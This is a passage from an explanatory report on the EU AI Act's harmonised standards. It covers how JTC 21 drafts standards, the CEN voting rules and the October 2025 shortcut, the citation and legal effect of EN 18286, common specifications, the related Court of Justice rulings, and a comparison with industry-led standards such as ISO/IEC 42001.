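An examiner could check whether each step took place and whether the company applied its criteria consistently. Judging the criteria themselves is harder. The company can estimate how many qualified women the tool will reject, but there is no accepted unit for the severity of a lost interview. The draft has an annex on fundamental rights, which includes a part on setting criteria for acceptable interference with them. Another annex covers objective evidence for such criteria. Both are "informative", meaning that they give guidance and contain no requirements, so an examiner couldn't fail the company merely for setting its criteria differently.

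This duty to measure and justify largely follows Gornet and Maxwell's advice to keep thresholds out of standards. CEN-CENELEC leave the acceptable level open for physical harm too, so its absence for rights does not show that the drafters care less about rights than about technical safety. For physical risks, providers can draw on engineers' long experience, and the draft borrows its definition of a risk management file from a standard for medical devices. Providers have much less settled practice to draw on when deciding how much interference with a right is acceptable.

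Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that standards bodies confined rights and ethics to technical reports, partly because their internal rules discourage them from dealing with legal compliance. The risk management draft goes further by applying its main requirements to fundamental rights. More detailed help may still come in a non-binding technical report on assessing impacts on fundamental rights, which Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists as planned. JTC 21 may also change the risk management draft in response to comments. The German enquiry ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

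### The twin-track proposal

If the choice of a fairness measure is political, a public body could make it, as Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, proposed in 2025. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their "twin track" plan.

On the first track, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would continue to write standards meant mainly to make products work together or to provide minimum levels of health and safety. The second track would cover products that affect many kinds of people in many settings, including cases where those people's interests conflict directly with the provider's or where protecting them is politically controversial. The Commission would preside over the drafting on this track and issue the result as common specifications.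 Yeung and Shaw want this work done through open public deliberation. They consider the AI Act standards a good example of what belongs on the second track, and saw JTC 21's missed deadline as a chance for the Commission to step in.

For the CV-ranking tool, the Commission would consult employers, applicants, equality bodies and software companies, then decide in public which measures a provider must report. Anyone could see who had argued for error rates and who for selection rates. This would be clearly better than a confidential working group, and the Commission would be politically accountable for its decision.

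The plan also has serious difficulties, because many standards would fit both tracks. The risk management draft uses a single procedure to cover both injuries from a surgical robot and discrimination by a recruitment tool. Splitting it would create two procedures that have to match, while moving all of it would give the Commission a large amount of ordinary engineering work. According to the University of Birmingham's summary, Yeung and Shaw acknowledge part of this problem and call for further analysis of the criteria for choosing a track and the procedures for the second one.

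The Commission also probably lacks the staff to write standards itself. Gornet and Maxwell cite research by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who found that limited technical means and staff already prevent it from examining finished standards comprehensively. To write them, it would need many more specialists, and many of these would probably come from the same companies and consultancies that now send experts to JTC 21. Large companies can also afford to take part in every public consultation. Setting up a new procedure would take time, and the duties for recruitment tools are due to begin in December 2027.

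Public drafting would not remove the conflict between the measures either. The Commission would face the same conflict in the example of the 45 men and 31 women, and a fixed threshold would be as crude in a common specification as in a harmonised standard. The case for the second track is therefore strongest for a few contested choices, such as which groups and measures every recruitment tool provider must report on. JTC 21 could keep the test methods, sample sizes and rules for records, where its engineers know more than the Commission does.

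## Comments, votes and the shortcut of October 2025

Once JTC 21's experts have agreed on a draft, the public can comment on it, and the national standards bodies normally vote twice, once during the public enquiry and again on the final text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the drafting committees, allowed JTC 21 to skip the second vote. They also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six late drafts. EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to be published, almost certainly went through both votes anyway.

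### The normal stages

Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a new project needs at least five national bodies to commit to taking part. Once it starts, no national body may publish a conflicting standard of its own. The project then goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Varies |
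| Committee agreement | JTC 21's chair decides whether there is consensus to send the draft out | Varies |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote | 12 weeks, or 16 if a national body asks beforehand |
| Resolution of comments | JTC 21 decides what to do about each comment | Varies |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | National bodies adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones | Normally six months for adoption |

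The enquiry and the formal vote together take only 20 weeks, so most of the years it takes to produce a standard go into writing the draft and dealing with comments.

Suppose the Dutch engineer's working group rejects her proposal that the dataset standard require a count of CVs from each group of applicants, and the Dutch committee submits it as a national comment during the enquiry. JTC 21 has to consider the comment, although it may leave the detailed work to the working group. If JTC 21 accepts the proposal, the requirement goes into the final text.

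New suggestions come too late once the final text has gone out. National bodies can't attach conditions to their formal votes, and CEN corrects only obvious editorial errors, apart from rare technical fixes to prevent a defective standard. Other comments wait for the next revision. The committee has to review a European standard at least every five years.

JTC 21 can also hold a second enquiry, but not a third. If the second shows there is still no consensus, the committee should abandon the project or consider publishing the text as another kind of document, such as a technical specification.

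### Consensus and sustained opposition

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for national bodies, defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The drafters must also have tried to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

After a working group's convenor has found consensus, JTC 21's chair checks for it again before the enquiry. An objection can stop a draft only if the objector persists, the issue is substantial, and the chair accepts that the objector represents an important interest. If the chair can't secure consensus or isn't sure there is any, the national bodies in JTC 21 can decide by majority. The committee must then record any sustained opposition, including from partner organisations that have no vote.

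For example, the trade union confederation ETUC might insist that the bias standard require companies to consult workers. A majority could still send the draft to enquiry without that requirement, and ETUC's objection would go on record. ETUC could then comment directly, because it is one of the 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). But its best chance to change the text comes earlier, when the working group is still looking for agreement.

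### How CEN counts the votes

JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, but only the members of the organisation that leads a project vote on the draft, according to CENELEC. CEN led the enquiries on EN 18286 and the logging draft, so its voting rules apply to both. A draft passes if:

- at least 55% of the national bodies that vote are in favour;
- the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that vote.

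Abstentions don't count towards either total. CEN expects a national body to abstain if the interested parties in its country cannot agree, or if nobody there has the expertise or interest.

For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice. The first count covers all 34 members, and the second covers only the 29 from EU countries, Norway and Iceland, leaving out the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. CEN's *Voting policy* explains that CEN and CENELEC adapted their rules to comply with the 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation law.

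Suppose everyone votes on the dataset standard and only Germany, France and Austria oppose it. The population figures are those CEN uses for 2026.

| Count | Bodies in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 31 (91%) | 467 of 628 million (74.3%) | Passes |
| The 29 from the EU, Norway and Iceland | 26 (90%) | 295 of 456 million (64.7%) | Fails |

Three countries can therefore hold up a standard that 31 national bodies support. If Austria had abstained, the draft would have passed in the second count, with 66.0% of the population. If the same thing happened in the formal vote, JTC 21 would have two weeks to discuss the matter before it went to CEN's technical board. If the board could not agree either, its members from the 29 countries would decide by a weighted vote.

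The second count also limits the influence of countries outside the EU. If Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom were the only opponents, the draft would get 62.1% of the population in the first count and fail. It would get 81.7% in the second, and CEN would adopt it. Of the three countries' standards bodies, only the German one would have to introduce the standard at home.

### What the technical boards decided

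The boards took a first step on 30 September 2025 when, according to ETUC, they paused the registration of new JTC 21 projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through their enquiries. This would leave experts with fewer other projects to work on.

At their meeting on 14 to 16 October, the boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry vote. They asked it to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the aim is to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

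The standards were well behind schedule, and the duties for high-risk systems were still due to apply in August 2026. In their presentation to the Council of the EU the month before, the standards bodies had explained that the standards were highly complex and the first of their kind. Many of the experts were also new to writing standards.

JTC 21's chair was more critical of some participants. In his mid-September slides, *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, Hallensleben (2025) complained of attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through the standards and wrote that some stakeholders put their own interests above the need for a timely compromise. The slides already listed "procedural exceptions" as a remedy, so the idea predated the October measures. As chair he could see these disputes closely, but he also had a reason to blame the delay on others.

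The committee's size made agreement harder. Hallensleben counted about 200 experts working directly in JTC 21 and more than 1,000 at national level, which explains why the Commission and the standards bodies have given two very different membership figures. Among other disagreements, safety specialists differed with security specialists, large companies with small ones, and industry with civil society.

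### The objections and the reply

Within days, leaders of several AI standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking for the normal process back, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that letting a handpicked group finish the drafts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS reports in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the accelerated drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that drafters expected the faster process to seriously harm standardisation.

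CEN and CENELEC replied that the decision was "exceptional" and meant to get the standards out on time (MLex, *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say*, 2025). In their own statement, they also called the measures temporary and pointed out that every draft would still go to a public enquiry open to all national bodies and stakeholders. They said they had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations. ETUC reported in November, without giving details, that the chair had drawn up a plan with the convenors and project leaders to address the experts' concerns.

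Whether the drafting group broke the rules is debatable. CEN-CENELEC's regulations assign drafting to working groups, and according to CEN's guide, the experts should reach consensus there before a draft moves on. Consensus is harder to reach when a working group sees a text only for final comments. But the regulations also allow the technical boards to decide how a committee should handle a project.

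The objection is stronger when it concerns who loses influence. National bodies keep their vote in the enquiry, while trade unions and consumer groups have no vote and depend on persuading other experts during drafting. The shortcut also applied to the drafts on bias and datasets, where these groups have some of the most to contribute. ETUC was still able to propose changes to the bias draft in spring 2026, so these groups were not shut out completely.

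The normal rules already allow JTC 21 to skip the formal vote, but only if the enquiry vote is positive and JTC 21 accepts no technical changes. Under the October decision, it can leave all the enquiry comments for the next version, which it is supposed to start preparing immediately after publication. If an equality body found that the method for measuring bias overlooked older women, JTC 21 could normally correct the method and put the new text to a vote. With the shortcut, it could publish the faulty method first, and providers could use it until the revised standard came out.

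A national body can still vote against the draft. Under CEN's guide, bodies that submit technical comments should vote yes only if they could accept the draft without those changes. A body with a serious objection therefore has more reason to vote no if a later vote may be skipped, and a few large countries could block a draft they would have accepted with corrections.

The measures also soon lost part of their justification. By December 2025, ETUC reported, the Commission had proposed applying the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available. Legislators eventually chose fixed dates instead, starting in December 2027, which gave JTC 21 more time to deal with comments before publication.

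### The path of EN 18286

EN 18286 was further along than the six delayed drafts. Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on its text on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began their meeting.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on the draft |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes after 12 weeks |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
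| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the standard |
| End of July 2026 | The standard is available |

The date of the formal vote comes from iTeh's standards catalogue, which lists "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" for 11 June, and the approval date comes from Digital Policy Alert. The Commission cited the standard three months later.

A single catalogue entry could be wrong, but two other pieces of evidence support it. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces part of the logging draft of May 2026, where the quality management standard appears as "FprEN 18286", the label for a text at the formal vote. If the vote took the usual eight weeks, it opened in mid-April and was still under way when the logging draft came out.

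After the enquiry, JTC 21 also changed the scope to focus on providers of high-risk systems. It therefore appears to have revised the draft in response to comments, as it would before a formal vote.

EN 18286 almost certainly used neither part of the shortcut. The formal vote closed 20 weeks after the enquiry, which left about 12 weeks to resolve comments and prepare the final text. The full shortcut could have saved up to 20 weeks, but it would have given companies a standard with a less precise scope.

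### How many standards there are

Published counts of the AI Act standards range from about ten to more than fifty because they measure different things. The Commission ordered standards on ten subjects, but JTC 21's whole programme is much larger. In July 2026, Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, counted 18 published documents and 35 in development. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* lists 24 published documents, perhaps because they were counted on a different date or in a different way.

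Many of these documents do not set requirements for complying with the Act. They include a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, another on environmental impact and several technical reports. BSI says one of the reports will introduce the coming standards to companies but contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, calls it incorrect to put the number of AI Act standards as high as 40. Such figures probably come from counting the whole programme, which had 37 activities in October 2024.

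By the best count, the Luxembourg list has nine main standards: EN 18286 and the first eight in the table below. The table's last four entries support them with test methods, a shared vocabulary or technical detail, for a total of 13. The table gives the latest dated information for the 12 besides EN 18286, and the status of an entry dated July 2026 may have changed since.

| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
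|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft dated May 2026; German enquiry ended 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | With the Commission for preview, November 2025; in development, July 2026 |
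| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft circulated March 2026; German edition of the draft dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Experts reviewed a draft in January 2026; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Testing computer vision | Committee draft expected November 2025; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Types of computer vision task | On a Cypriot list of public enquiries, with the date 6 July 2026 |
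| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Testing language processing | Committee draft out for comment, November 2025; in development, July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical basis for logging | Final draft by early June 2026; in development, July 2026 |

The Cypriot date comes from CYS, the country's standards body. The dataset entry for prEN 18284 differs from CEN-CENELEC's 2025 annual report, which gives November 2025 as the start of the enquiry. ETUC expected only a working draft of that standard in December 2025, so the annual report probably confuses it with prEN 18286, whose enquiry was open at the time.

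The Luxembourg list contains no general standard on accuracy or robustness, two of the Commission's ten subjects. In November 2025 a draft on both had the number prEN 18229-2, but by July 2026 JTC 21 had reassigned that number to transparency. The list covers only the main projects, so a draft on accuracy and robustness may exist under another number. The test methods for language processing might help the CV-ranking company measure accuracy, but not every high-risk system works with language or images.

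The shortcut has not brought the drafts back on schedule. In September 2025 Hallensleben expected most enquiries to start between November and February. While the enquiry on EN 18286 was open, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* said the risk management draft was expected to follow "soon", but that draft is dated May 2026. If the enquiry on bias began in November 2026, when the German edition of the draft was due, it will run until about February 2027. JTC 21 would then miss its target of late 2026 for that standard even if it skipped the formal vote.

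## How a finished standard gains legal effect

A finished standard has no effect under the AI Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, three months after CEN and CENELEC approved the text. For most of that time, a company could buy the standard and follow every clause without gaining a presumption of conformity. In July, BSI was advertising its British edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The claim was premature, and too broad for a standard that deals mainly with quality management.

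### How the Commission checks a standard

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must establish that a standard matches its request and satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. It can pay outside experts, called harmonised standards assessment (HAS) consultants, to check the texts and advise it on citation. For AI, it decided to use its own staff. In reply to the Ombudswoman's questions about the review, the Commission named two units of its AI Office, which supervises how the Act is applied, and said they could draw on the Joint Research Centre.

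The officials use the same checklist as the consultants, and the Commission agreed on its contents with CEN and CENELEC. Several of its criteria are awkward for AI standards. The right-hand column lists possible difficulties, not the Commission's findings.

| Criterion on the checklist | Possible difficulty for the AI standards |
|---|---|
| The requirements agree with EU legislation | International texts often define risk differently from the Act |
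| The standard does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably | The bias draft deals with bias that the provider did not intend, which officials could see as narrowing Article 10 |
| The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices | The risk management draft lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk |
| Tests are reproducible and can show compliance objectively | Some AI systems give different answers to the same input |
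| Requirements concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources | EN 18286 is almost entirely about how a company works |

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists random behaviour and dependence on data among the reasons AI is unusually hard to standardise. A CV-ranking tool built on a language model might rank the same applicant third in one run and ninth in the next. Drafters can still write a reproducible test for the tool, but they have to specify how many times to run it and how to report the spread of results.

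The Commission could hardly apply the last criterion strictly to EN 18286, because it had ordered a standard on quality management and Article 17 itself regulates the company. Taken literally, the criterion would have ruled the standard out. The checklist was made for products, so the Commission will have to use some judgement with the other AI standards too. For risk management, for example, it has to decide whether a limit that the provider sets and justifies still counts as an arbitrary choice.

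The same unit of the AI Office supplies five of the seven officials who follow JTC 21's work and also takes part in the final review. This lets officials warn the experts about a problem years before the text is finished. The Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants, serious faults often emerged only once a standard came up for citation. But officials who have spent years advising a committee may find it harder to reject the result than a consultant reading it for the first time.

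### Citing, restricting or refusing

If a standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover, the Commission has to publish its reference without delay. Otherwise, it can refuse, or publish the reference with a restriction, which withholds the presumption of conformity from part of the standard. In 2015 it imposed such a restriction on a standard for earth-moving machinery because of a clause on the driver's view from the cab. It could similarly publish the reference of the AI dataset standard but withhold the presumption from a clause on whether data are representative. Providers could still follow that clause, but they would have to show by other means that they met that part of Article 10.

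The European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard before or after its citation. The Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference.

An objection can also start with a single faulty product. Suppose the Dutch market surveillance authority finds that the CV-ranking tool breaches the Act, although the company followed a cited standard on bias. The authority can order the company to correct the tool and can also report that the standard is flawed. If the case goes to the Commission and the Commission agrees, the AI Act requires it to review the standard under the same objection procedure. Article 82 also lets authorities demand corrections to a system that complies fully with the Act if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

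### What the citation of EN 18286 covers

Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the law, largely determines what a provider can claim. The table applies the CEN-CENELEC draft of October 2025 to the CV-ranking company. JTC 21 revised the text after the enquiry, so the published annex may differ in places.

| Legal duty | Entry in the draft annex | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
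| Article 11(1), first sentence: prepare technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | Covered | That its procedure for preparing and updating the documents is sound |
| Rest of Article 11: what the documents must contain | Not listed | Nothing. It has to check the contents against the law itself |
| Article 17: quality management | Mostly covered | That most of its procedures meet the Act |
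| Article 17: the part on risk management | Covered only if risk management complies with Article 9 | Nothing until it has shown that it complies with Article 9 |
| Article 72: monitoring after sale | Covered | That its monitoring plan meets the Act |

The annex can't settle whether the claims about Articles 17 and 72 are legally correct, because that depends on Article 40(1) of the AI Act, which creates the presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) refers to "the requirements set out in Section 2", which are Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, EN 18286 therefore gives a presumption only for the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation.

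The wording of other EU law makes the literal reading harder to dismiss. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation presumes that devices conforming to cited standards meet its requirements, and adds that the same rule applies to companies' duties, including quality management and monitoring after sale. The AI Act has no such sentence. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, but also orders a standard for Article 17. When the European Parliament and Council amended Article 40 in July 2026, they changed the second paragraph, on the Commission's requests, but not the first.

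The Commission takes the broader view. It assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity for Article 17, and rejected the standard because of its content. That assessment would have been pointless if no standard could give such a presumption. A recital in the Act also describes harmonised standards as a way to show compliance with the regulation as a whole.

The broader reading will probably prevail, because otherwise the Commission's whole procedure would achieve very little. A national authority is also unlikely to argue that a standard the Commission has just cited has almost no legal effect. But the Commission can't extend the presumption by citing a standard, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 40(1) means. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence like the one on medical devices.

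If a court did adopt the literal reading, a company that followed EN 18286 would still have good evidence of a proper quality management system. But it would have to persuade the authority with that evidence, as it would with any other standard.

### What a provider must do without a cited standard

A provider must list in its technical documentation the cited standards it applied, in full or in part. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met each requirement and list any other standards or specifications it used. The CV-ranking company can rely on EN 18286 for much of its quality management, but for now it has to explain its own methods for data, accuracy and human oversight.

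Unlike recruitment tools, biometric systems such as software that recognises faces in a crowd may need an outside assessment. The provider may assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements in Section 2. It has to use a notified body if:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- it has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
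- common specifications exist but it has not applied them;
- the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

EN 18286 leaves nearly all of Section 2 to other standards, so biometric companies cannot use it to avoid assessment by a notified body. If the Commission has not cited those standards by 2 December 2027, when the duties begin, every company that places a new face recognition system on the market will need an outside assessment. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of a private firm.

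The notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can ask for access to the data used to train and test the system. For biometric systems, its certificate lasts at most four years before the company needs a new assessment. A company that can apply the full set of standards avoids this assessment, so the late standards burden biometric companies more than the recruitment software company.

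### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and at least one of the following must be true:

- none of the standards bodies accepted the request;
- they did not deliver the standard by the deadline;
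- the standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

The Commission must also not have cited a standard covering the same requirements, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. The Act does not define "reasonable".

The standards bodies missed the August 2026 deadline for most of the standards, so the Commission could already use the delay as a ground for common specifications. It is harder to judge whether the Commission expects to cite a standard soon, and this varies by subject. The drafts on risk management and logging have been out for comment, which suggests that they could be cited before the duties begin. The case for common specifications is stronger for accuracy and robustness, if JTC 21 really has no separate draft on either.

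The condition on fundamental rights is unusual for a product law, and it gives critics of the standards a legal argument. If the final bias standard let a company exclude discrimination that followed from its own specification, equality bodies could ask the Commission to refuse citation and write a common specification that covered such discrimination. But the Act contains no test for when a standard addresses rights sufficiently, so the Commission would decide. If the Commission had already cited the weak standard, it would presumably have to withdraw the citation before writing a common specification.

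This power falls well short of the "twin track" that Yeung and Shaw proposed, since the Commission can use it only after the normal process has failed. While drafting, the Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, small firms, civil society and academics. A committee of member states then votes on the text, but the Act doesn't require open public deliberation. Common specifications are also temporary, since the Commission has to repeal them when it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

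Common specifications would also be harder to depart from than harmonised standards. A provider that departs from a common specification has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, while one that departs from a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the law.

In February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning any common specifications for the Act because it preferred to help JTC 21 finish the standards. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would be quicker and could help the CV-ranking company understand what authorities expect, but it would not give the company a presumption of conformity.

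Article 41 has the same gap as Article 40(1), because for high-risk systems it covers only the requirements in Section 2. If the Commission had rejected EN 18286, it would have had a weak legal basis for replacing it with a common specification on quality management.

### Standards as part of EU law

The legal importance of citation comes partly from a dispute over cracked floors in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building was badly damaged. The builder sued the supplier, and their contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret a document written by a private body.

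In October 2016 the EU Court of Justice said that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard is part of EU law. CEN had written the text, but the Commission had ordered it, supervised the work and given the text legal effect by publishing its reference. If a Dutch and a German court disagree about a clause in EN 18286, either can ask the Court to interpret it.

The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not determine whether the stone was good enough under the contract. The presumption was meant to let products circulate in the EU, whereas the builder's claim concerned what the supplier had promised. An employer who sues the CV-ranking company over a bad tool could probably make the same argument, even if the company had followed every cited standard.

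After the ruling, the European Commission wrote guidance for officials on when to cite a standard and revised its template for standardisation requests. It also moved references to standards from the Official Journal's C series, for notices, to its L series, for legislation. That is why EN 18286 gained its legal effect through a numbered implementing decision.

If standards are part of the law, people should arguably be able to read them for free, but national standards bodies sell them, and the income helps fund the standards system. In 2018 the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

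The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024. It reasoned that people need to know what the law requires of a product, and that a standard that gives a presumption of conformity can affect their rights. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, so the ruling entitles people to obtain the four texts from the Commission but not necessarily to republish them.

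The European Commission reads the ruling as covering only cited standards, so anyone has been able to obtain EN 18286 on request since it was cited. A rejected job applicant could request it to find out what procedures the CV-ranking company claims to follow. The applicant would have no such right to the drafts on bias and datasets, which matter more to the case.

The ruling also worries ISO and IEC, because many European standards contain their texts. In late 2024 they brought a case before the General Court against the Commission's decision to release harmonised standards that include their material. The case matters for AI because EN 18286 borrows some clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, and the planned technical standard for logging comes entirely from ISO and IEC. If the two bodies fear that citation will cost them sales, they have less reason to let CEN and CENELEC reuse their work, and the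 European bodies would have to write more of their own.

Adach lists access to harmonised standards and uncertainty about their legal status among the problems behind the Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation. Legislators could use the regulation to settle a question the Court left open: who pays for standards if everyone can read them for free.

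## Whether industry-led standards are faster and more detailed

Critics compare the AI Act standards with ISO/IEC 42001, which companies could already use in 2023. They argue that industry quickly writes standards that engineers can apply, while the EU's standards arrive late and cover technical matters better than rights.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 seem to have taken about equally long to write. ISO and IEC published their standard 31 months before EN 18286 came out, but they had also started almost three years earlier. The industry-led texts are not consistently more detailed.

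### The case for industry-led standards

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) presents private standards as the best realistic way to govern AI, though not an ideal one. It gives two reasons why governments are slow. Officials have to go through comment periods, impact analyses and reviews, often repeating them for each update, and they learn about new technology late because they don't work in the laboratories that develop it. Company engineers do, and they can start a new standards group without waiting for a legal mandate.

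Two of their examples come from the AI Act. EU officials spent more than a year on a bill designed for AI systems that each serve a particular purpose. Then ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and legislators had to rework the bill to cover general-purpose models. Under the final Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A few months after the Act became law, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with much less computation. The EU can change the threshold, but only through a formal procedure.

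Harmonised standards have an extra step, citation, after they are completed. In January 2022 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute described concerns that long delays between a European standard's completion and its citation could leave Europe behind international standards. It also reported the worry that international standards might not respect EU rights.

Companies are already adopting other AI standards while the EU drafts its own. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* reports that participants at a 2026 summit said organisations may be concentrating on technical standards while laws such as the AI Act develop. If customers and auditors get used to industry's methods first, companies will have little enthusiasm for different European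 ones.

However, Mueller and Yoo mainly compare private standards with legislation. Harmonised standards are also written by private bodies that work by consensus, so much of the argument about slow officials doesn't apply to them.

Company experts did not keep the international committees up to date on generative AI either. Hallensleben reported in January 2025 that ISO and IEC did not yet have a draft standard on it. SC 42 had set most of its programme between 2018 and 2021, and its experts were busy with that work. The engineers who knew most about generative AI worked for companies such as OpenAI and Google, which were competing fiercely and did not prioritise standards work.

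### How long each text took

The table compares seven texts. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations from the US agency NIST. Another is C2PA, a specification for recording the origin and edit history of photos, videos and other files, written by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

| Text | Who led the work | Starting point | Publication | Months |
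|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | First plenary, 30 September 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 9 |
| C2PA 1.0 | Coalition of companies and media organisations | Founding of the coalition, February 2021 | January 2022 | 11 |
| IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias | IEEE, an engineers' association | Listed project approval, 21 September 2023 | 24 January 2025 | 16 |
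| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US government agency | First request for public input, July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 |
| IEEE 3198, on measuring fairness | IEEE | Project approval, 10 November 2022 | 26 May 2025 | 31 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | About August 2020 (estimate) | 18 December 2023 | About 40 |
| EN 18286 | JTC 21 | Commission's request, 22 May 2023 | End of July 2026 | 38, or 41 to citation |

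The dates for the two IEEE standards come from the association's catalogue pages for the bias standard (IEEE, 2025) and the fairness standard (IEEE, 2025). The starting date for ISO/IEC 42001 is an estimate. Its catalogue entry, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), gives a due date of 26 August 2023, and ISO normally allows a project up to 36 months. If this one had the full 36 months, it began in August 2020 and finished almost four months late.

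The fastest text came from a process the Commission organised, and one of the slowest came from ISO and IEC. How decisions are made seems to affect speed more than whether industry or government starts the work. The experts who led the Code of Practice consulted about a thousand participants but did not need their agreement. C2PA's members only had to agree among themselves. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC all need national bodies in dozens of countries to approve their drafts.

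### When the work began

The ranking depends heavily on when the count starts. IEEE's catalogue suggests that its bias standard, IEEE 7003, took 16 months. But Horizon, a British research institute, congratulated the people involved on a "7-year journey" in its news item *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* The September 2023 approval therefore probably renewed an older project. If the count covers all seven years, IEEE 7003 took about 84 months and drops from third place to last.

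Other projects also take longer when measured from an earlier starting point. Adobe launched a predecessor of C2PA in November 2019, and counting from then would make the specification's development 26 months instead of 11. The US Congress ordered the NIST framework in a law that took effect in January 2021, about two years before the framework was published.

The closest comparison is in quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 cover similar subjects and both came from formal standards bodies. The next table shows the months to publication from three starting points.

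| Starting point | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| The committee begins work on AI | 60 to 71 months (SC 42, 2018) | About 61 months (JTC 21, June 2021) |
| The project or request begins | About 40 months (estimate) | 38 months |
| Public comments close | About 11 months | About 6 months |

The third row's date for ISO/IEC 42001 is 2 January 2023, when comments closed in the United Kingdom according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. Deadlines in other countries may have differed slightly.

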